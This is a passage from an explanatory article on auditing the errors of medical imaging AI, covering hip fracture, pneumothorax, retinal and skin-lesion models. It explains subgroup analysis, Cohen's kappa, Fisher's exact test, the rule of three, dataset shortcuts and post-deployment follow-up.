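The planned analysis divided the films into 15 overlapping groups by sex, age, and the location and severity of the fracture. The lowest AUC in any group was 0.964, for nine subtle fractures, and the study found nothing obviously wrong. Reading the ten errors then raised the suspicion about abnormal bones, which were not one of the 15 groups. They were missing partly because the fracture types covered only broken hips, with no category for a deformed but unbroken hip that the model could wrongly flag.

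Oakden-Rayner and colleagues see the main strength of error auditing as that it needs no predefined list. Working without a list also saves work. The chest-drain audit needed one yes/no mark on each pneumothorax film, whereas a full list might have needed dozens. Lists also go out of date, because new treatments leave new marks on images and new diseases appear. A list of pneumothorax types based on a medical textbook might well have covered cause and size but left out the drain.

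Planned labelling still has advantages over an audit. It gives an error rate for every subclass on the list, including those where the model does well. If an audit report does not mention elderly patients, the reader cannot tell whether the auditor checked them. A fixed list also lets researchers compare two models, or the same model before and after retraining. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes performance on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. It adds that the dataset must contain the information needed to identify those subsets, so whoever collects the images has to plan for them.

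The main weakness of an error audit is that it depends on what the auditor can see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expect that some subclasses will not be visible on the image at all. Software can reduce this dependence somewhat. For example, simple clustering partly separated chest films with a drain from those without one.

### Putting the suspicion into words

"The model struggles with odd-looking hips" works as a reading note, but it is too vague for anyone else to use to sort new cases. The hip audit counted a hip as abnormal if it had a disorder of bone growth, a severe deformity of the head of the thigh bone, or the altered bone texture of Paget's disease. It also defined how far a fracture had moved. "Mild" meant up to the thickness of the bone's hard outer layer, "moderate" meant up to half the width of the bone, and "severe" meant anything more.

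Small differences in how a rule is worded can greatly change the result. Oakden-Rayner checked the CXR14 labels under two rules. The permissive rule accepted a label if the film could plausibly show the finding, and the strict rule was closer to normal clinical practice. For infiltration, a vague term for hazy areas in the lung, 66% of the labels were correct under the permissive rule and 36% under the strict one. For pneumothorax, 90% were correct under both. Vague findings evidently need much more careful definitions than distinct ones.

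The team might state the chest-drain suspicion as "Among films that show a pneumothorax, the model misses those without a chest drain more often than those with one." They would add a rule for marking which films show a drain. The rule might count any tube that ends in the space around the lung, even if only part of it is visible, and exclude feeding tubes, breathing tubes and monitor wires. This statement is usable because it specifies the cases, the feature and the type of error clearly enough that it could be shown to be false.

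The rule also has to cover doubtful cases. Cheplygina and colleagues used a five-point scale from 0 (certainly absent) to 1 (certainly present), plus a mark for unusable images. They kept only the films on which both annotators were certain, which left 3,543 of the original 3,709. Excluding doubtful films is reasonable for training data, but in an audit it could remove the cases that are difficult for the model, so the auditor should also report how the model did on those films.

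An auditor may have more suspected failure modes than time to test them, since testing each one may mean labelling hundreds of cases. Liu and colleagues suggest ranking them by risk. The hip audit scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant a possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. The scores are subjective and do not measure safety, but they give the team a reason to investigate a rare, dangerous error before a common, harmless one.

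### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two auditors can check whether a category means the same thing to different people by applying it separately to the same cases. They need a shared list of categories and, ideally, cases that neither used to write the definitions. In the invented example below, two auditors read 100 missed pneumothoraces and decide whether each is faint.

| | Auditor B: faint | Auditor B: not faint | Total |
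|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: faint | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Auditor A: not faint | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 45 = 85 films, or 85%. But two people who answered at random would also agree on some films. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each auditor uses each answer. Auditor A calls 50% of the films faint and auditor B 45%, so by chance they would both say "faint" on 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of films and both say "not faint" on 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%. That makes pₑ = 0.50, and

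κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

The auditors achieved 70% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. The formula stays the same with more than two categories, and pₑ is the sum of the chance agreements over all the categories.

The correction matters most for rare categories. Suppose each auditor marks 6 of the 100 films as poorly exposed, but only 2 films are on both lists. They agree on 92% of films, which is higher than before, but 90 of those 92 films are ones that neither auditor marked. Chance agreement is now 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, so kappa is only 0.29.

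In the study by Cheplygina and colleagues, the non-experts' marks on films from a second collection, PadChest, agreed well with the existing labels. Kappa was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes, which enter through the neck, and 0.72 for chest drains, values conventionally graded "almost perfect" and "substantial". For pneumonia, different sets of labels for the same CXR14 films had almost no agreement beyond chance, perhaps because doctors need more than an X-ray to diagnose it. If agreement on a category in an audit is that low, the auditors should look at the films they disagreed on, rewrite the definition and try again on new cases.

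High agreement shows that people can apply a category consistently, but the category may still not explain the errors. For nearly every film, two radiologists would probably agree on whether it contains a drain, but there are at least three possible reasons why the model did worse on films without one.

The usual interpretation is that the model may have learned to look for drains. Another possibility is that untreated pneumothoraces are harder to see, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest may exaggerate the gap.

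Wrong labels are the third possibility, and they could matter a lot. In the earlier review, 40% of the pneumothorax labels on films without drains were wrong, though that figure probably comes from only about ten films. Suppose the same share of the undrained test films labelled as pneumothorax did not show it, the audit kept the original labels, and the model scored these films like any other film without the condition. The AUC on the mislabelled films would be 0.5, so a model with an AUC of 0.95 on the genuine cases would appear to have an AUC of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, which is the reported figure. Label errors would explain less of the gap if the mislabelled films looked more suspicious than average, as they may have.

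To separate these explanations, a team could confirm each pneumothorax with a CT scan and compare treated and untreated cases of the same size, or digitally remove the drain from a film and see whether the model's score falls. Better agreement about drains could not show which explanation is correct.

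## Testing whether a suspected pattern is real

After reading the errors, an auditor knows what share of them have the suspected feature. To show that the feature marks a failure mode, the auditor instead needs the error rate among all cases that have it.

### From the share of errors to the error rate

Suppose a model checks 1,000 invented X-rays that all show a collapsed lung. As in the chest-drain audit, the model does worse on patients without a drain.

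| | Collapsed lungs | Misses | Error rate | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 800 | 80 | 10% | 44% |
| Without a drain | 200 | 100 | 50% | 56% |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 100% |

An auditor who reads the 180 misses finds that 56% have no drain. This is evidence of a problem because only 20% of all the collapsed lungs had no drain. If that share had also been 56%, a model that was equally good with and without drains would have produced the same mix of misses.

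Bayes' rule connects the two numbers:

P(feature | error) = P(error | feature) × P(feature) / P(error)

Here that is 0.50 × 0.20 / 0.18 = 0.56. Dividing both sides by P(feature) gives a more useful form:

P(feature | error) / P(feature) = P(error | feature) / P(error)

The left side is how over-represented the feature is among the errors, 0.56 / 0.20 = 2.8. The right side is the error rate with the feature divided by the overall error rate, 0.50 / 0.18 = 2.8. The same rule helps rule out false patterns. Drains are under-represented among the misses, because they appear in 44% of the misses but in 80% of the patients. The 44% might look like a pattern if considered alone.

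The base rate has to come from comparable cases, meaning all cases with the condition for false negatives and all cases without it for false positives. If the auditor added 9,000 X-rays of healthy lungs, none with a drain, the base rate of "no drain" would rise to 92%, and the 56% would look reassuringly low.

A quick check needs only a sample of the correctly handled cases. The model detected 820 of the collapsed lungs, and 100 of those (12%) had no drain, so a random sample of 100 detected cases would contain about 12 without a drain. The auditor can compare the odds of having no drain among the misses (100 to 80) with the odds among the detected cases (100 to 720), which gives a ratio of 9. The odds of a miss are also 9 times as high without a drain (100 to 100) as with one (80 to 720). Epidemiologists rely on this equality in case-control studies, where they compare patients with a sample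 of healthy people instead of examining a whole population.

In targeted relabelling, the full version of the check, the auditor records whether the feature is present in every comparable test case, both those the model got right and those it got wrong. The auditor then computes the error rate with and without the feature. As in blind adjudication, whoever does the marking should not know which cases the model got wrong.

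### The hip fracture audit

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, used targeted relabelling on the hip fracture detector. They had trained the model on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and held out another 4,577 from its emergency department. They randomly drew 400 hips from the held-out images, 200 with a fracture and 200 without, which was the most they thought busy doctors would agree to read. The reference standard was unusually good because surgeons had operated on 91% of the fractures in the larger set, and the researchers followed the patients' records for at least six months.

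The model had an AUC of 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.988 to 0.999), compared with 0.969 (0.960 to 0.978) for five radiologists. The published text lists the model's ten errors as "nine false negatives and one false negative", but the last should be a false positive, since the reported specificity was 99.5% on 200 unbroken hips.

The planned subgroup analyses had shown nothing obviously wrong. The model did slightly worse on patients over 80, with an AUC of 0.988, but so did the radiologists. The radiologists had a higher AUC than the model in only one subgroup, the nine subtle fractures.

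To test the suspicion about abnormal bones, the researchers relabelled all 400 films and found six hips with either Paget's disease or a severely deformed femoral head, the ball of the hip joint. The model was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

The planned analysis could not have revealed the audit's other surprise, the missed fracture with badly displaced bone, because the AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. This fracture must therefore have scored higher than virtually every unbroken hip but still below the model's threshold of 0.62. To find misses, an auditor needs each subgroup's error counts at the model's threshold as well as its AUC.

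### What three errors in six cases can show

The 2.5% overall rate includes the abnormal hips, so the fairer comparison is with the other 394.

| | Errors | Correct | Error rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal bones or joints | 3 | 3 | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| All other hips | 7 | 387 | 1.8% | 0.7% to 3.6% |

Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, asks how often chance alone would produce a cluster like this. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 hips, the probability that exactly k of them landed on the six abnormal ones would be

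P(k) = C(6, k) × C(394, 10 − k) / C(400, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding the probabilities for three or more gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0002, or roughly 1 in 4,600.

That calculation pools missed fractures and false alarms, which an auditor would normally keep separate. Among broken hips, the model missed two of the three abnormal ones and seven of the other 197 (p = 0.005). Among unbroken hips, it flagged one of the three abnormal ones and none of the other 197 (p = 0.015). Each result is weaker evidence than the pooled one, and the second depends on a single film.

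The interval in the table is wide, so the audit established little about the size of the problem. It is a binomial interval, calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible count because the usual approximation fails in small samples. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a study of how researchers check dataset labels, uses the same kind of interval and recommends giving one with any stated error rate. For abnormal hips, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in eight to about seven in eight, so 50% is not a reliable measurement of how often the model fails on them. But even the low end, 12%, is more than three times the top of the range for the other hips. The counts are much better evidence that the model does worse on abnormal hips than that it fails on half of them.

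These figures are also sensitive to the relabelling. If the person marking the films had overlooked three abnormal hips that the model read correctly, the true error rate would be three in nine, or 33%, and the p-value would be 0.0009.

### Choosing the feature after seeing the errors

The p-value of 0.0002 is valid only if someone chose the feature before looking at the errors. In the hip audit, the radiologist chose abnormal bones as the feature because they seemed too common among the errors, then tested it on a set that contained those same errors, a practice statisticians call double dipping.

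When an auditor looks for many features, one can easily recur among the errors by chance. Suppose an auditor checks ten errors for 20 features, such as a rotated pelvis or a dark exposure. Each feature appears on one film in ten, independently of the others, and none affects the model. A particular feature has a 7% chance of appearing in three or more of the ten errors, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 77%.

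If the auditor had a list of features, a simple correction would be to multiply the p-value by the number of features on it. The hip result would then stay below the usual 0.05 limit unless the radiologist had considered about 230 features, which is fairly reassuring. But nobody can count the features an expert takes in at a glance, and the radiologist also decided what the category included after seeing the errors. Paget's disease and a deformed femoral head are different abnormalities, and being free to combine them makes it easier to find a cluster by chance. The pattern is probably real, but the p-value overstates the evidence for it by an unknown amount.

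Some methods account for the fact that the reviewer searched the data to find the pattern. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes bounds that hold for many groups at once, even if the auditor picks the groups from the data. One example uses 4,000 simulated cases and a model designed to give a range that contains the right answer 90% of the time. The method produces bounds that are valid for 1,275 overlapping groups together, and shows with 95% confidence that the range contains the right answer at least 80.2% of the time in every group of a certain width. Covering so many groups at once makes the bounds loose. The method also needs a defined collection of groups, so it suits groups based on age or test results better than groups based on a radiologist's impressions.

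### Testing on a fresh sample

A simpler fix is to write down the suspected feature and the rule for marking it, then test only that feature on a separate set of cases. The ordinary p-value is valid again because those cases did not influence the choice of feature.

*Using Recursive Partitioning to Find and Estimate Heterogenous Treatment Effects* (2018), a paper on finding groups of people who respond differently to a treatment, calls this "honest" inference. This inference treats the chosen group as fixed, so it can show whether that group really differs, but not whether a second search would have picked the same group. That is usually enough for an error audit, because a hospital wants to know whether the model fails on abnormal hips, regardless of what another auditor might have found.

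Testing a suspected pattern on separate cases requires more data. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) uses simulations to compare honest inference, which estimates the effect in a group from data that weren't used to find it, with double dipping, which uses the same data for both. The simulations used 1,000 people to find a group and another 500 for the honest estimates, which were less precise because they used only the smaller sample. Some double-dipping methods did reasonably well, but they relied on statistical models that fitted the data, and no such model exists for how a radiologist notices a pattern.

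The hip researchers already had a fresh sample, because 4,177 labelled hips remained in the larger set after they drew the 400 films. The paper's sensitivity and specificity imply that the model made about 70 errors on the whole set, and the auditor had read ten of them. If 1.5% of the remaining hips were abnormal, as in the 400, about 60 would be abnormal. The model would make about one error on those 60 if its error rate were the same as on other hips, about seven if the rate were 12%, and about 30 if it were 50%. Thirty errors in 60 would narrow the interval for the error rate to between 37% and 63%.

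A fresh sample should leave out the opposite hips of the 400 patients already used, because most patients in the larger set contributed both hips and Paget's disease of the pelvis may affect the appearance of both. Only about one in ten of the remaining hips was broken, so the sample would contain some 50 abnormal hips without a fracture but only six or seven with one. It would therefore test the suspicion about false alarms much better than the one about missed fractures.

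A sample from another hospital would show whether the pattern holds elsewhere, but it may contain too few relevant cases, and the model may perform differently there. The researchers also ran the model on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center. At the same rate of abnormality, only one of those would be abnormal. The model's sensitivity at its original threshold fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, although its AUC was still 0.980. The comparison group has to come from the same hospital as the cases under test, because anyone who compared abnormal hips at Stanford with ordinary hips in Adelaide would attribute errors to the abnormal bones when the change of hospital had caused them.

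### The dispute over statistical reliability

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledged that their hip audit relied on one person's interpretation and on very small groups, so a reader could reasonably doubt that its findings are statistically reliable. They called such concerns "orthogonal" to the purpose of the method, which is to discover possible sources of poor performance, not to demonstrate a robust effect. They deliberately did no significance tests. Liu and colleagues take a similar view of subgroup analysis in general, warning that small groups reduce its power (the chance of detecting a real difference) and that testing many groups produces false findings. They therefore recommend confirming any suspicion in a large enough sample.

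The reply is a convincing defence of investigating patterns that aren't statistically significant. If the model had misread only one of the six abnormal hips, its error rate there would have been 17%, about seven times the rate on the others, but the p-value would have been 0.14. An auditor who ignored every pattern with a p-value above 0.05 would miss most leads about rare conditions, where an overall score is least likely to reveal failures. Checking a false lead takes some of a radiologist's time, but ignoring a true one could leave fractures undiagnosed.

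It is less convincing as a defence of the researchers' conclusions. The paper's summary lists "an increased error rate on cases with abnormal bones" among the barriers to safe deployment. In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), Oakden-Rayner says that the model "produces a cluster of errors in cases with abnormal bones". These are claims about how the model behaves, and such claims need statistical support whatever the purpose of the search that led to them. Liu and colleagues are more careful about the same result. They call for further monitoring, and suggest excluding deformed hips from the model's intended use only if these prove to cause a failure mode.

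A cluster of three errors is reason enough to examine more films, and perhaps to have a doctor double-check such hips in the meantime, but it is a poor basis for telling a buyer or a regulator how often the model fails. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which looks for patient groups on which clinical models disagree, makes a similar distinction. It presents its results as a guide to where to investigate, not as proof that a model is biased or unsafe, and recommends that subgroup audits report their statistical power and any correction for multiple tests.

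### Features that occur together

A fresh sample can confirm that the model does worse on cases with a feature, but the cause may be a confounder, another feature that usually accompanies it. In the invented example at the start of this section, the model might do worse on collapses without a drain only because most of them are small.

| | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Small collapse | 44 misses in 80 (55%) | 99 misses in 180 (55%) |
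| Large collapse | 36 misses in 720 (5%) | 1 miss in 20 (5%) |
| All | 80 misses in 800 (10%) | 100 misses in 200 (50%) |

The totals and the gap between 10% and 50% are the same as before, but among collapses of the same size, the drain makes no difference to the miss rate. This changes little for a hospital, because the model still misses half of the patients without a drain. But a developer would need to add more small collapses to the training data, since adding large ones without drains would not help.

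Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will often perform differently on two groups if one has a larger share of hard cases. They suggest weighting the cases so that the groups have the same mix before comparing them. In the example, 90% of the collapses without a drain are small. Giving the drained cases that mix changes their error rate to 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 5% = 50%, and the gap disappears.

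Weighting works only if the right variables are chosen to weight by, and that choice depends on assumptions about what causes what. It also needs enough cases of every combination of those variables. Here the model missed one of only 20 large collapses without a drain, so the miss rate is 5%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 25%.

With several features to disentangle, researchers usually turn to logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant:

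ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of an error, and each x is 1 if a case has a particular feature and 0 otherwise. Raising e to the power b₁ gives the odds ratio for the first feature among cases that are alike in all the others.

The mammogram study *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* did this for 6,142 suspicious regions and 7,248 normal ones. Breast density varies with race and falls with age, so a model that does badly on dense tissue can appear to do badly on younger women. After adjustment, the number of statistically significant comparisons fell from 12 of 14 to five for false negatives, and from seven of eight to two for false positives. Both of the remaining false-positive comparisons were for dense breasts. Age no longer predicted false positives once the regression adjusted for density.

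Distorted breast tissue (architectural distortion) remained a strong predictor of misses after adjustment for other features. The model found 81% of the regions with distortion, against 92.7% of suspicious regions overall, which implies an unadjusted odds ratio for a miss of roughly 3.4. The adjusted ratio was 2.6 (interval 1.8 to 3.6), so the other features seem to explain some of the gap but not most of it.

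Besides confounding, the choice of test probably helps explain why so many associations vanished after adjustment. The unadjusted tests were t-tests on 200 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws from the same test set. Redrawing adds no new patients, but a t-test treats each redraw as an independent observation, so even a trivial difference can look highly significant. The same tests gave a p-value of 0.575 for architectural distortion, which is hard to reconcile with the gap in detection. The adjusted odds ratios and their intervals are more trustworthy than a comparison of how many associations were significant before and after adjustment.

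Sometimes the confounder is how common the disease is. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* examines a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 94%. The condition was present in 10% of some patient groups and 24% of others. With the same sensitivity and specificity in both, accuracy would be 89% in the first and 83% in the second, because the model is worse at recognising enlarged hearts than normal ones. Comparing false negative and false positive rates separately avoids this problem. According to the same study, apparent differences in how chest X-ray models perform on men and women often come from tubes and other support devices.

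Ten errors are too few for a useful regression, but simple arithmetic can test one rival explanation in the hip audit. Paget's disease mainly affects older people, and the model did slightly worse on patients over 80, so age might be the real cause. There were 225 films from that age group. Even if all ten errors had been among them, the error rate would have been 4.4%, and at that rate the chance of three or more errors in six hips would be less than 1 in 500.

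## Why a pattern may be missing from the cases reviewed

Even a perfect auditor can notice a failure mode only if the cases under review include enough of its errors. A rare kind of case may produce too few errors. A model that relies on a shortcut may make no errors in the test, because the shortcut gives the right answer on every test case. In everyday use, a patient whose disease the model missed may go home without anyone noticing the error.

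### Rare kinds of error

Suppose that one kind of case accounts for a share s of all the model's errors, and that an auditor reads n errors drawn at random from a large pile. Each error has a probability of 1 − s of being some other kind, so

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 2% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.364, or about 64%. But a single odd case rarely looks like a pattern. In the hip fracture audit, the radiologist had three errors with abnormal bones to go on. For the chance of at least three, subtract the chances of exactly none, one and two:

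P(at least three) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ − ns(1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½n(n − 1)s²(1 − s)ⁿ⁻²

Here that is 1 − 0.364 − 0.372 − 0.186, or about 8%.

| Share of all errors | 50 read: one or more | 50 read: three or more | 300 read: one or more | 300 read: three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 1% | 95% | 58% |
| 2% | 64% | 8% | over 99% | 94% |
| 5% | 92% | 46% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 99% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

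A model can fail severely on a rare subclass that accounts for few of its errors. Suppose a model misses 10% of all collapsed lungs, but misses half of those in a subclass that makes up 1 in 250 collapsed lungs. By Bayes' rule, that subclass accounts for only 0.004 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2% of the misses.

Most audits have fewer than 300 errors to review. The hip fracture data that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used in 2019 included 643 fractures, and the model's sensitivity of 98.1% implies about 12 misses. Only 29 of the fractures were subtrochanteric (just below the hip, in the upper thigh bone), and the model's sensitivity on them was 95.7%, or about one miss. The true miss rate for these fractures could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%, and an auditor would have had only one missed film to review.

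An enriched sample can help reviewers find rare patterns because it deliberately includes more of the important cases than ordinary practice would supply. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) describes a sample of 13,896 mammography examinations with 1,254 breast cancers, or 9%. An AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10, and 26 of the cancers got the lowest score. If 8 in 1,000 examinations involved a cancer, a random sample of the same size would contain about 111 cancers, and only about two would have the lowest score.

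Enriching a test set for cancer as a whole produces more misses of every type, including types nobody has thought of. It is more efficient to enrich for one rare subclass, but someone first has to suspect that the model misses it. With either method, the evaluator has to weight the cases back to their ordinary frequency before calculating the positive predictive value, which would otherwise be far too high.

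### When there are no errors to read

A subclass with no observed errors may still be one on which the model fails. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that would still produce a clean run one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a model makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, is good once n is above about 30. In the same hip data, the model missed none of the 192 moderately displaced fractures, so its miss rate on them could still be as high as about 1.6%.

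In *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort brain scans into five rare diseases. It classified all 200 test images correctly, 40 for each disease. With no errors in 40 images, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the error rate for each disease at 7.5%. The published intervals go up to 8.8% because they are two-sided, with 2.5% in the upper tail instead of 5%.

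Both limits assume 40 independent cases. The public dataset does not identify patients, so several images may come from one person's scan. If the 40 images came from ten patients, and the model was always right or always wrong about a given patient, the exact limit would be 26%.

The rule also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Bachir and colleagues did not check whether images of different diseases also differed in size or processing, and they warn that the model may have used such differences to tell the diseases apart. If so, a perfect score would be weak evidence that it can recognise disease.

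### Shortcuts that the test data share

This happened in a study of eye disease, *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* (2026). Alutaibi and Alazmi pooled 11,223 retinal photographs from three public collections and trained five neural networks to classify each one as normal or as showing one of six diseases. The best network reached an average accuracy of 95.5%, but they withdrew their conclusions after auditing their data.

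The images of diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) came from files 1,024 pixels wide, and the rest from files 512 pixels wide. Width alone was enough to tell whether an image was labelled diabetic retinopathy in 11,221 of the 11,223 cases. All five networks had a sensitivity of 100% for the disease, so a reviewer would have had no false negatives to examine. The held-out test set had 1,051 images of the disease, and with no misses among them, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 0.3%. That limit applies only to images with the same width shortcut.

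The errors that did occur were mostly between diseases that look alike, such as glaucoma and hypertensive retinopathy (retinal damage from high blood pressure). The files for these diseases were all 512 pixels wide, so the networks could not use width to tell them apart. An auditor reviewing the errors would therefore have seen mostly cases that the shortcut could not solve. These errors were misleading, and the original analysis took them as evidence that the networks were using genuine signs of disease.

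The usual way to find a shortcut is to review cases the model got right, which works if the shortcut is visible, like a chest drain or surgical ink. That would probably have failed here too, because an eye specialist would have seen real diabetic retinopathy in the correctly flagged images, and the width of an image file can't be seen by looking at the image.

Alutaibi and Alazmi found the problem by comparing each image's source with its label. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.9996. They then resized every image to the same dimensions and reduced it to 22 numbers describing colour and framing, with no anatomical detail. A simple classifier could still identify the source collection from these numbers with 97% balanced accuracy, compared with 33% by chance.

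This second check matters because the networks never received the original width. Preprocessing had shrunk every image to 300 pixels or fewer, so if the networks recognised the source, they must have used traces like colour and framing. The researchers did not directly test whether the networks recognised the source, for example by giving them healthy eyes from the collection with the wide files. Still, the perfect scores of five very different networks are strong circumstantial evidence that they did.

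A further check found that the left and right eyes had the same labels in all 1,965 patients, which is implausible because eye disease is often worse on one side. The original analysis had copied each patient's diagnoses to both eyes. A model can learn to repeat this error, and its predictions then match the incorrect labels and are not counted as wrong.

The researchers rebuilt the dataset from one collection, with a separate label for each eye, and trained nine networks. The networks' averaged output detected 80.3% of the diabetic retinopathy in a new test set, missing 46 of 234 affected eyes. It called 41 of those 46 normal, so an auditor now had missed cases to review. The change cannot all be attributed to the shortcut, because the labels and the mix of images also changed.

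The rebuilt data may contain other shortcuts. The remaining collection came from several Chinese hospitals and three makes of camera. Colour and framing still predicted the disease 8.2 percentage points better than chance, and the researchers could not identify why. The paper also leaves part of the original data unexplained. It traces all the wide images to a single collection, listed as having 3,662 training images, but the pool contained 7,012 images of diabetic retinopathy.

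Before an audit, it is worth tabulating the labels against every recorded property of the files that is unrelated to disease, such as source, scanner, date and dimensions. If any of these predicts the label well, the team needs test cases where that property predicts the wrong label.

### Patients and places outside the test set

A test set from one hospital cannot contain the errors that a model will make on another hospital's patients or scanners. Alutaibi and Alazmi also ran their rebuilt system on 721 images from India. It recognised 19 of 46 eyes with pathological myopia, a severe form of short-sightedness that damages the retina, compared with 38 of 39 in the original test set. An auditor would have had 27 missed cases to review from the Indian images, but only one from the original set.

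The system still ranked the Indian images well, with an average AUC of 0.978, compared with 0.942 for the same four categories on the original test set. The misses may therefore come partly from its decision rule, which nobody had adjusted for a different mix of diseases. Alutaibi and Alazmi list this as one possible explanation but did not test it.

Such failures also occur in models that don't analyze images. *Bias in medical AI* (2024) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After deployment, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, performing much worse than initial reports had suggested.

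Auditing errors on data from another site can reveal patterns missing from the original cases, but the new data may also lack relevant cases. For example, the Indian images included no eyes with cataract, glaucoma or hypertensive retinopathy, all of which the model was supposed to recognise.

Researchers may exclude some cases before testing begins. Alutaibi and Alazmi left 1,089 of 7,000 eyes out of their rebuilt dataset because those eyes had more than one of the listed diseases or none of the listed labels. The excluded eyes included 161 with drusen, deposits typical of early macular degeneration. An error review of this dataset cannot show whether the model would call those 161 eyes normal, which a doctor would not do.

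A product's safety rules can also exclude cases. DERM is an AI system that British hospitals use to decide which suspicious skin lesions need a specialist. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports on 14,500 cases at two hospital trusts, 3,575 of which DERM did not assess. The researchers, some of whom worked for DERM's maker, Skin Analytics, listed the reasons in a later *Response* to critics (2024). The reasons included the lesion being too large (786), open or ulcerated (693), or obscured by hair, tattoos or scars (588).

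Staff sensibly sent these patients to a dermatologist, so reviewing DERM's errors cannot show how it would perform on such lesions. DERM also does not assess palms, soles or skin under the nails, where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. Of the 94 lesions with a final diagnosis in patients with the two darkest skin types, only one was an invasive cancer. DERM referred it correctly, but with only one case, the exact upper limit on the miss rate is 95%.

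NICE, Britain's health technology assessor, has partly addressed this in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025). NICE requires a health professional to review lesions on black or brown skin while the company gathers evidence on DERM for three years. It also asks for study sites with varied populations and a count of the lesions DERM cannot assess, with reasons.

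### Misses that surface late or never

Once a model is in use, its false positives are much easier to find than its false negatives, because usually only the patients it flags get more tests. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in north-west England. The percentages they report for the 353 lesions with both a usable AI diagnosis and a biopsy result imply about 162 false positives and seven false negatives.

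DERM had labelled three of the seven cancers as a precancerous condition, and those patients saw a dermatologist in person anyway. The other four were found only because the hospital had a dermatologist remotely review every case that DERM would have discharged. The reviewers looked at 311 lesions for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis, discharged 231 and sent 80 to a clinic. Doctors biopsied 35 of those 80 and found the four cancers. If DERM had acted alone, all four patients would have been discharged and nobody would have recorded an error. The 231 lesions that the reviewers discharged were not biopsied, so some of them may also have been cancers.

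Unequal follow-up also makes the model's sensitivity look higher than it is. Suppose a model flags 90 of 100 cancers and misses the other ten. If doctors biopsy every flagged lesion but only two of the missed cancers, the apparent sensitivity is 90 / 92, or 98%, and the auditor sees two misses instead of ten. Earnshaw and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95.3% and acknowledge that this figure does not fully describe how DERM would perform alone.

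The earlier report by Thomas and colleagues shows that an absence of misses is hard to interpret. Dermatologists acting as second readers reviewed every case that DERM marked for discharge. They found 12 cancers with the first version of the software and none with the second, out of 1,783 cases. Thomas and colleagues concluded that hospitals could safely drop the second reading for low-risk lesions.

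In a commentary of the same title, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) noted that the share of all patients with a recorded cancer had dropped between the two versions, from 15.9% to 8.0% at one trust and from 15.5% to 9.7% at the other. New software should not change how many patients have cancer, so they suspected that many results were still pending. Thomas and colleagues replied that they had not counted pending cases as benign, but they accepted that more missed cancers might emerge. They had also looked for patients who returned with the same lesion and found none, but the second version had been running for only about six months.

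The rule of three applies only to cases whose true answer is known, and most of the 1,783 cases had no biopsy. Finding no cancers among them therefore doesn't establish a miss rate below 0.17%, as the rule would otherwise imply. Earnshaw and colleagues later found four cancers in 311 cases, or 1.3%, and even the low end of the 95% interval, about 0.35%, is twice that limit. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and patients differed, and perhaps the software did too.

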